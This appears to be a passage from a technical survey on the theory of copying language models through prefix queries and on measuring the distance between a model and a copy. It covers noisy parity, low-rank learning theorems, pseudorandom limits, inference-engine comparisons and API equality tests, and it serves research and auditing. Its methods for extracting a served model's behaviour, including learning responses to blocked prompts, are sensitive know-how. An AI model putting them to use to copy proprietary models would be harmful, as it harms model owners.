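The copier can still try batches of 100 equations until one has no errors. This happens with probability 0.9^100, or about once in 38,000 batches, so a laptop can solve the problem at n = 100 within minutes. At n = 1,000, the same method needs about 6 × 10^45 batches. A method by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman has the best known growth rate for constant noise. Its running time and number of samples both grow roughly as 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

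### Whether noisy parity is still hard in late 2026

The hardness of noisy parity is an assumption that nobody has proved. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual version, that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once n is large.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The result does not refute the noisy parity assumption, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial, as the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman already does for noisy parity.

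Papers from September 2026 still treat noisy parity as unsolved. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) lists a polynomial-time method as an open question. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), no such method is known even when the noise rate falls as (log² n)/n. At a rate of (log n)/n, waiting for an error-free batch of samples takes only polynomial time.

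### Reading the secret one bit at a time

With prefix queries, the copier sets bit i to 1 and the rest of the first n bits to 0. The parity is then 1 if i is in the secret subset and 0 otherwise, so the last bit gives the answer, apart from the noise. The copier repeats the query, takes the majority, and moves on to the next i.

By Hoeffding's bound, the majority of m replies is wrong with probability at most exp(−2 × 0.4² × m). To keep the total error at 1%, each of the 100 positions may fail with probability 0.0001, which takes 29 repetitions, or 2,900 queries. Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the bound reduces this to 13 repetitions, or 1,300 queries. For n = 1,000, the bound gives 36 repetitions, or 36,000 queries. The only computation needed is counting the replies.

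This method uses more queries than the 420 samples that are in principle enough to determine the secret. No other choice of prefixes could save many queries either. Whatever the prefix, the last bit of a reply carries at most 0.53 bits of information about the secret, and the other bits carry none. By Fano's inequality, finding 100 secret bits with a 1% chance of error therefore takes at least 185 queries.

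Coding theory explains why choosing the prefixes saves time. The last bits are like an encoded message received over a noisy channel, and the prefixes determine the error-correcting code. Ordinary samples give a random code, for which nobody knows a fast decoder. A copier who chooses the prefixes can choose a code that is easy to decode. The simplest such code repeats every bit 29 times.

### Rare prefixes, known and unknown

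In the example with n = 100, each prefix the copier uses has probability 2^−100, so it would practically never appear in ordinary samples. Replacing one query on a known prefix of probability p takes about 1/p ordinary samples, as with any conditional query.

How much this helps depends on the copier's goal. If the copy is wrong after one prefix of probability p and right everywhere else, its total variation distance from the original is at most p. A copier aiming for ε = 0.01 can therefore ignore any single prefix with probability below 0.01. For a prefix that matters on its own, querying it directly reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of 100. This is consistent with the earlier bound, under which conditional queries can't exponentially reduce the number of queries needed for copying.

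The saving can be much larger when users choose the prefix. Somebody who asks a language model a specialised question begins with text the model would hardly ever produce unprompted, and cares only about what follows. Direct queries save the full factor of 1/p in copying the model's behaviour after that text.

But the copier has to know which prefix to query. Suppose a model produces 80 fair coin tosses, except that after one secret setting of the first 40 bits it produces only zeros. A copier who knows the setting can confirm it with one query. Otherwise, the copier has to try the settings one by one, as with the secret half-string that made support size hard to estimate. This takes about 550 billion guesses on average, while ordinary sampling takes about 1.1 trillion samples, so prefix queries hardly help.

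An unknown prefix is much easier to find if the copier can work it out one bit at a time. Suppose that whenever the bits so far match the secret, the same model produces the secret's next bit with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The whole prefix still appears in only about one in 750 million samples. But the copier can sample the first bit 415 times, fix it to the more common value, and do the same for each later bit. This finds all 40 bits in 16,600 queries, with at most a 1% chance of getting any of them wrong.

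### Theorems for low-rank models

Querying a single 1 at a time is a trick for noisy parity. Kakade and colleagues asked whether prefix queries also help with hidden Markov models, a much larger class that includes noisy parity. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each symbol depends only on the current state. Four states per position are enough for noisy parity, because the state only has to record the next bit and the parity so far.

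This class, too, can be learned from few samples by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed samples most probable, but nobody knows a fast way to compute those parameters. A 1987 result of Angluin's gave reason to hope that queries would help. Her fast algorithm reconstructs a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects strings) by asking whether it accepts particular strings. Kakade and colleagues describe their algorithms as generalisations of hers.

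Their theorems apply to any distribution of low rank. For a given prefix length, imagine a table with one row for each prefix and one column for each possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of the continuation given the prefix. The distribution has rank r if, for every prefix length, at most r rows are enough to write all the others as weighted sums. A hidden Markov model's rank is at most its number of states, and can be much lower. Noisy parity has rank 2 because the probabilities of continuations depend only on the parity so far, so each table has at most two different rows.

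Kakade and colleagues proved one theorem for exact probabilities and another for sampled continuations. The second also requires the distribution to have high enough "fidelity", a spectral property, because the running time grows as fidelity shrinks. Noisy parity meets this condition, but some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the guarantee useless for them. It was not known whether the condition was necessary until Liu and Moitra removed it.

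Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, consider hidden Markov models too simple to generate meaningful text. They use a table of logits instead of probabilities. The logit of a symbol is its log probability minus the average log probability over the alphabet. Each row still corresponds to a prefix, and each column to a continuation paired with a candidate for the symbol after it. A model has logit rank d if this table has rank at most d, and approximate logit rank d if the table is close, on average over text from the model, to one of rank at most d. Noisy parity has low rank in this sense too.

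The table summarises the four theorems. In each of them, the copier ends up with an efficient description of a nearby distribution.

| Theorem | Assumption about the original | What a query returns | Computing time is polynomial in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues, exact | Rank r, symbols are bits | The exact probability of a chosen continuation | r, n, 1/ε |
| Kakade and colleagues, sampled | Rank r, fidelity not too small | A sampled continuation | r, n, alphabet size, 1/ε, 1/fidelity |
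| Liu and Moitra | Rank r | A sampled continuation | r, n, alphabet size, 1/ε |
| Golowich and colleagues | Approximate logit rank d | All next-symbol log-probabilities | d, n, alphabet size and the remaining parameters |

Polynomial time can still be very long. Liu and Moitra's theorem doesn't specify the exponents, and the Qwen alphabet has 151,643 tokens, so even the square of its size is about 23 billion.

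The guarantees also concern total variation distance, so a copier can meet them and still miss rare behavior. The model that produces zeros after a secret 40-bit prefix has rank 2, so Liu and Moitra's theorem covers it. But fair coin tosses are within 2^−40 of that model, so the copier can satisfy the theorem without finding the secret.

### How close real language models come to low logit rank

In the theorem of Golowich and colleagues, the copier can't choose the accuracy freely. The distance between copy and original is at most a polynomial in the average error of the low-rank approximation, the rank d, the alphabet size and the string length. The approximation error therefore has to shrink quickly as d grows, to at most 1/d^C for some large constant C.

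Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo2-1b, an open language model, using 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. For ranks d between 5 and 500, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in rank reduces the error by only 37%. If the bound on the distance contains at least one factor of d for each factor of the error, raising d makes the bound worse.

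They acknowledge the mismatch in the exponent but still consider the theorem the first full learning guarantee for a class that plausibly includes modern language models. The measurements support part of this claim. The error hardly changed when they used a table with a quarter of the entries, which suggests the pattern would continue in a much larger one. But at the measured rate, the theorem does not cover OLMo2-1b.

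The structure is useful in practice even without the guarantee. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on the small model TinyStories-8M with rank 4,000, learned to write readable but clumsy sentences, such as one about "a big house, where a family lived in the house". Golowich and colleagues also report earlier experiments that generated a model's continuations of some prompts by querying it only on unrelated prompts. This works because a row of a low-rank table is a weighted sum of other rows. Blocking certain prompts may therefore not prevent a copier from learning how the model would have responded to them.

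This approach depends on logit access much more than the low-rank theorems do. The average in the definition of a logit covers every symbol in the alphabet, including the least likely. If a symbol has a probability of one in a billion, a copier who sees only samples needs about a billion of them to see it once, and many more to estimate the logarithm of its probability.

### A model that prefix queries do not help to copy

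Some models can't be copied efficiently even with chosen prefixes. Let the first n bits, x, be fair coin tosses again, and let the last bit be F(x), where F is a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the secret key can compute F quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish F from a truly random function.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of this property, which holds when the inputs are random, from a strong form, which holds even when an algorithm chooses its inputs adaptively. The difference matters for noisy parity, which appears to be hard to learn from random prefixes but is easy to learn from chosen ones. The argument here needs the strong form.

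No efficient copier can always get within distance 0.4 of this model, because it could then be used to tell F from a random function, which no efficient algorithm can do. In the original, the last bit always equals F(x), so it would equal F(x) in at least 60% of strings drawn from such a copy. If F were truly random, its value at any x that the copier had not queried would be a fresh coin toss, and the copy would be right only half the time (ignoring the tiny share of prefixes already queried). Checking a few hundred strings from the copy would be enough to tell the two cases apart. Queries with shorter prefixes don't help, because the original fills in the missing bits with coin tosses, which the copier could toss itself.

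A copy that tosses a coin for the last bit is at distance 1/2 from the original, and no efficient copier can do noticeably better. The obstacle is computing time, as in noisy parity. A few hundred queries normally determine a 128-bit key, but finding it may take a search through 2^128 keys.

This model doesn't contradict Liu and Moitra's theorem. Its rank must grow faster than any polynomial in n, or their algorithm would copy it.

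The limit assumes that strong pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved. But Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build them from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) note in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that almost any problem that is hard on average yields a one-way function, given very mild structure. Noisy parity is such a problem, so if it is hard to learn from samples, some other models are hard to copy even with chosen prefixes.

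### What this means for trained models

The pseudorandom model shows that no fast method can copy every model that is fast to run. Any general theorem about copying therefore needs an assumption that excludes such models, as low rank does. By hiding a key in the weights, an owner could also build in a component that no efficient copier can reproduce.

Such a component might protect very little, because a copier could replace it with a pseudorandom function that uses a different key. The copy would still be at distance about 1/2 from the original, but a user with neither key who could query only one of the two models could not efficiently tell which it was. If the component affected only one string in a thousand, the distance would be at most about 0.0005.

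Neural networks can represent functions of this kind. Qian proves that certain small networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples, even for a quantum computer, if standard problems about general lattices are hard in the worst case. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices.

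Training wouldn't necessarily produce such a function, even though a network can represent it. Training is an efficient algorithm, so if it could learn a pseudorandom function from input-output examples, it could be used to distinguish that function from a random one, which no efficient algorithm can do. A model trained only on such examples therefore can't have learned the function, unless the key was in the data or somebody put it into the weights.

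This doesn't make trained models easy to copy. A developer may have trained on worked solutions that the model never shows, or may have used far more computing power than the copier has. "Efficient" also describes how copying time grows with size, not how long copying one particular model takes. To estimate that, a copier needs to know how closely the model fits a structure such as low logit rank, and at what rank.

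## Measuring how far a copy is from the original through prefix queries

A copier still has to check how close the finished model is to the original, because the learning theorems guarantee a close copy only if the original meets their assumptions. The direct check is to estimate the total variation distance between the two models. This is a distribution testing problem, since the answer is a single number. A customer comparing a cheap provider with an expensive one needs the same kind of estimate. Price and colleagues note that a provider also needs it to check whether a cheaper way of running a model changes its output.

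An equality test is too strict for this purpose, because it may reject a copy that differs only slightly from the original. Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, point out that most applications need two distributions to be close, not identical.

The distance is also easy to interpret. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two models writes a string, and someone who sees only the string guesses which model wrote it. At distance 0.1, the best possible guesser is right 55% of the time. Practitioners more often measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it is infinite whenever one model can write a string that the other cannot. That happens if one provider samples from the 20 most likely tokens and the other from the 30 most likely, or if one filters out swear words.

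### Exact probabilities

Price and colleagues draw strings X from one model, P, and score each by its relative shortfall under the other model, Q, defined as max(0, 1 − Q(X)/P(X)). Adar and colleagues average the same quantity when they estimate distances with arbitrary conditional queries. Suppose P gives three strings the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 for the first string and zero for the other two, so its average over draws from P is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals the distance between P and Q.

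With logit access, n queries are enough to compute the probability of a string of n symbols using the chain rule. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's bound 150 strings are enough to estimate the distance to within ±0.1 with probability 90%, whatever the length of the strings. For n = 100, each string takes 100 queries to P, which generate it and give its probability under P, and 100 queries to Q, which give its probability under Q. The total is 30,000 queries. The general formula, n/ε², gives 10,000 because it omits constant factors.

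Any algorithm with logit access needs on the order of n/ε² queries in the worst case. In the hard case, the first few bits of a string select a block, and within each block both models follow the same secret path of nearly n bits. The models can differ only in the last bit. In some blocks it is a fair coin toss under both models, and in the others the two models always give opposite values. The distance between the models is the share of blocks where they give opposite values. A query reveals at most one more bit of a path, so it takes about n queries to reach the end of a path and learn which kind of block it is in. Estimating the share to within ±ε requires checking about 1/ε² blocks.

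### Sampled symbols

If a query returns only a sampled symbol, the algorithm has to estimate every next-symbol probability by repeated sampling. For bit strings, Kumar and colleagues draw about 1/ε² strings from Q. At each position in a string, they sample the next bit until it has matched the string's bit about n/ε² times.

Estimating a bit's probability by sampling until the bit appears takes few samples from the model that produced the string. A bit with probability p takes an average of 1/p samples to appear once, but only a fraction p of strings contain it, so the average over strings is two samples per appearance. But the other model may almost never produce the same bit. Kumar and colleagues "tame" P by mixing a few coin tosses into each of its next-bit distributions, which changes P by less than ε and leaves no bit with a probability far below ε/n. An appearance then takes at most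 about n/ε samples. Multiplying 1/ε² strings, n positions, n/ε² appearances and n/ε samples gives n³/ε⁵ queries. For larger alphabets, the mixing must cover every symbol, which raises the total to n³|Σ|/ε⁵. With the Qwen alphabet of 151,643 tokens, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 1.5 × 10^16 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the published version of this work, *Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2025), Meel, Kumar and Pote call their method the first distance estimator to need only polynomially many conditional queries.

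For bit strings, Adar's simulator lowers the total to about n²/ε⁴ queries, since it uses n²/ε² queries per string and about 1/ε² strings are enough.

Price and colleagues avoid taming by changing the score. They toss a coin to decide which model generates each string, and average |P(X) − Q(X)|/(P(X) + Q(X)), which also equals the distance. If P almost never produces X, this score is close to 1 and the exact value of P(X) hardly matters. The number of queries then depends on K, the largest number of symbols that can follow any prefix, rather than the size of the whole alphabet. For a model that samples from its 20 most likely tokens, K is about 20. K was 3% to 10% higher on average in measurements on five Qwen models, because small numerical fluctuations change which tokens make the top 20.

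With r samples per prefix, the average squared error of a score is at most about nK/r. Setting r = nK/ε² reduces this to about ε². Taking that many samples at each of n positions in each of 1/ε² strings requires n²K/ε⁴ queries in total. For n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the total is 2 billion queries, again ignoring constant factors.

### Multilevel estimation

Rough estimates of the scores would take fewer queries, but averaging them over many strings does not remove their error. For example, if the two models are identical, every true score is zero, and sampling error can only push the estimates up.

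Multilevel estimation, an established technique in statistics, measures this bias separately. The algorithm first computes rough scores for about 1/ε² strings and averages them. It then takes half as many new strings, scores each one twice, once as before and once with twice as many samples, and averages the differences between the two scores. It repeats this step, each time halving the number of strings and doubling the samples. Adding all the average differences to the first average gives an estimate with the same small bias as the most precise scores. The later steps need only a few strings because the two scores for each string are nearly equal, so their difference varies little.

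The table shows the allocation for n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, with constants dropped.

| Level | Samples per prefix | Strings | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 million |
| 1 | 4,000 | 50 | 20 million |
| 2 | 8,000 | 25 | 20 million |
| 7 | 256,000 | 1 | 26 million |

Each level takes about n²K/ε² queries, and the number of levels grows only with log(1/ε), so the total is also about n²K/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. In this example, that is 2 × 10^7 queries, compared with 10^4 for logit access. This doesn't contradict Adar's proof that estimating one string's probability to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes about n²/ε² prefix queries, because the multilevel algorithm estimates most strings' probabilities much less accurately than that.

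For 40-bit strings, where K = 2, the formula gives 320,000 queries at ε = 0.1. The best prefix tester for equality uses about 4,000, so measuring the distance takes about 80 times as many queries as testing equality. Both counts omit constant factors.

### The remaining factor of n

Price and colleagues prove that an algorithm that receives sampled symbols needs at least about nK/ε² queries, up to a factor of log K. They build a model from each of two distributions over K − 1 symbols. Each model outputs zeros, but at each position it has a 1/n chance of outputting a symbol drawn from its distribution, after which it outputs only zeros. When n is large, about 63% of strings contain such a symbol, so the distance between the models is about 63% of the distance between the two distributions. Estimating the distance between the distributions takes about K/ε² ordinary samples, up to a factor of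 log K, and a query after a run of zeros returns such a sample with probability 1/n.

The argument depends on each query returning only one symbol. If queries returned whole continuations, 63% of those returned for an empty prefix would contain an escape.

The dependence on K and ε is therefore known up to logarithmic factors, but the upper bound grows as n² and the lower bound only as n. At n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the number of queries needed could be anywhere from 200,000 to 20 million. Adar's lower bound does not close this gap, because an algorithm might estimate the distance without estimating any string's probability accurately.

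Many services that report probabilities give slightly different values when a query is repeated, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is handling. Price and colleagues describe this noise by σ, the typical relative error of a reported probability. They assume the errors are independent and average to zero. A sampled symbol can then be treated as a very noisy report that assigns probability 1 to the symbol drawn and 0 to all others, with σ² at most K − 1. The same multilevel algorithm works at any noise level and takes about (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries.

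| What a query returns | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper bound in the example | Lower bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sampled symbol | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 10,400 | 10,000 |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The example again uses n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, with σ = 0.019 in the middle row. The table omits constants and logarithms. When nσ² is below 1, noise makes little difference and the upper and lower bounds match. At σ = 0.019, this holds for strings of up to about 2,800 tokens.

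### Two engines running the same weights

Price and colleagues tested their method on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines (programs that run a model and serve its output). Both ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with identical weights, and sampled each token from the 20 most likely. Each engine generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from a request for a story about a robot learning to paint.

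The engines have built-in functions that return the probability of a given text, but these functions use a different computation from the one that generates text. SGLang's function gave probability zero to 37% of the strings that SGLang had just generated. Price and colleagues instead scored each string by making the engine generate text again, replacing its choice at every step with the string's next token, and recording the probability the engine had computed for that token.

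The estimated distance was 0.586, which means the best possible guesser could identify the engine from a single 500-token story 79% of the time, even though both engines use the same weights. About half the distance comes from strings that contain a token outside the other engine's top 20. The rest comes from small differences in the probabilities of tokens that both engines allow, typically about 5% per token. If these differences are independent, the two engines' probabilities for a whole 500-token string typically differ by a factor of three.

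ε = 0.1 is a demanding target for a copier at this length, because a copy that met it would be closer to the vLLM version of the model than the original weights were when run on SGLang.

The result also depends heavily on how the engines run and what they write.

| What varies | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Number of most likely tokens allowed: 5, 20, 100 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.45 |
| Prompt: coding task, story | 0.37, 0.59 |
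| Strings scored together in one batch: 256, 512, 1,024 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.42 |

The distance is smaller for code, probably because code's tokens are more predictable and the engines disagree less about predictable tokens. The batch experiment rescored the strings from the original batches of 512, so its other two values are not exact distances between the engines at those batch sizes. They still show that a server's workload can affect the distance about as much as the prompt does. Price and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports such a distance should also report the length, the truncation and the serving conditions.

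The noise was small. In the main measurement σ was about 0.0003, and the highest value was 0.019, for vLLM with batches of 256. Another experiment, which compared programs for computing attention, a central step in these models, shows why repeating queries is still useful. One comparison was between cuDNN and an automatic setting that selects cuDNN. With few repetitions the two seemed to differ, but as repetitions increased, the estimated distance fell to the level found between cuDNN and itself. For two programs that compute different probabilities, the estimate settled at a positive value.

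In practice, multilevel estimation saved less than the theory might suggest. For strings of 2,000 tokens, the best fixed number of repetitions, chosen with hindsight, needed up to 1.3 times as many queries. With batches of 1,024, multilevel estimation saved nothing because there was almost no noise to average out.

The difference between logits and samples was much larger. On an artificial pair of models with a known distance of 0.388, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled symbols as with exact probabilities. On the engines' strings, a simple estimator that drew 500 samples at every position gave a value far below 0.586. A typical string contains at least one token with a probability of about 0.0008, which 500 samples miss about two-thirds of the time. Ignoring constants, the formula for sampled symbols gives about 10,000 samples per position at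 this length for even the roughest level of the multilevel method.

### Testing equality from samples alone

Customers can also test for equality without choosing prefixes within the reply or seeing any probabilities. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect replies to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, and count the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test rejects equality if replies from the same source match at noticeably more positions than replies from different sources do. The statistic is an instance of maximum mean discrepancy, a general way to compare two samples by the average similarity of their members.

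With 25 prompts, about ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

So few samples are enough because the test's statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position, and not on any relationship between positions. For example, the noisy parity model with η = 0.1 is at distance 0.4 from fair coin tosses, but each individual bit is fair in both. This test could not tell them apart with any number of samples, whereas querying one fixed prefix a few dozen times would show that the last bit is biased given that prefix.

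Later work found the test less sensitive than these results suggest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced smaller models with versions compressed to lower numerical precision. The test detected this less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms. It worked better on larger models, but its power fell to the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version. Cai and colleagues set the rejection threshold by shuffling the two samples together, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power, so this choice may explain part of the disagreement.

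Cai and colleagues also found that the test can reject an honest provider that uses different inference software, and they treat this as a false result. The engine measurements suggest that the rejection may be correct, because two engines with the same weights can have different output distributions, which a sufficiently sensitive equality test should detect. The customer needs to know whether the difference is larger than one would expect from a change of software, and that requires measuring the distance between the distributions.

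*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of a trusted local copy to get more information from each reply. The test scores a reply by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where that score falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the scores of the local model's own replies to the same prompt. If the models are equal, this position is uniformly distributed, so equality testing becomes a form of uniformity testing. With the same number of queries to the service, the test detected compressed, fine-tuned and partly substituted models more often than the test of Gao and colleagues.

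Access to the service's own probabilities helps even more. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token per query and compare its average log probability over time. This detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But because the test is so sensitive, detecting a change does not show that it is large enough to matter.

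Not every service provides the necessary probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, several other providers for one or five, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock for none. Some providers had restricted access after researchers showed how to reconstruct full logit vectors from these probabilities. The restriction makes copying harder, but it also means that an honest customer gets only sampled symbols. With samples alone, the best known method of measuring the distance takes about 2,000 times as many queries in the example with n = 100 and K = 20.
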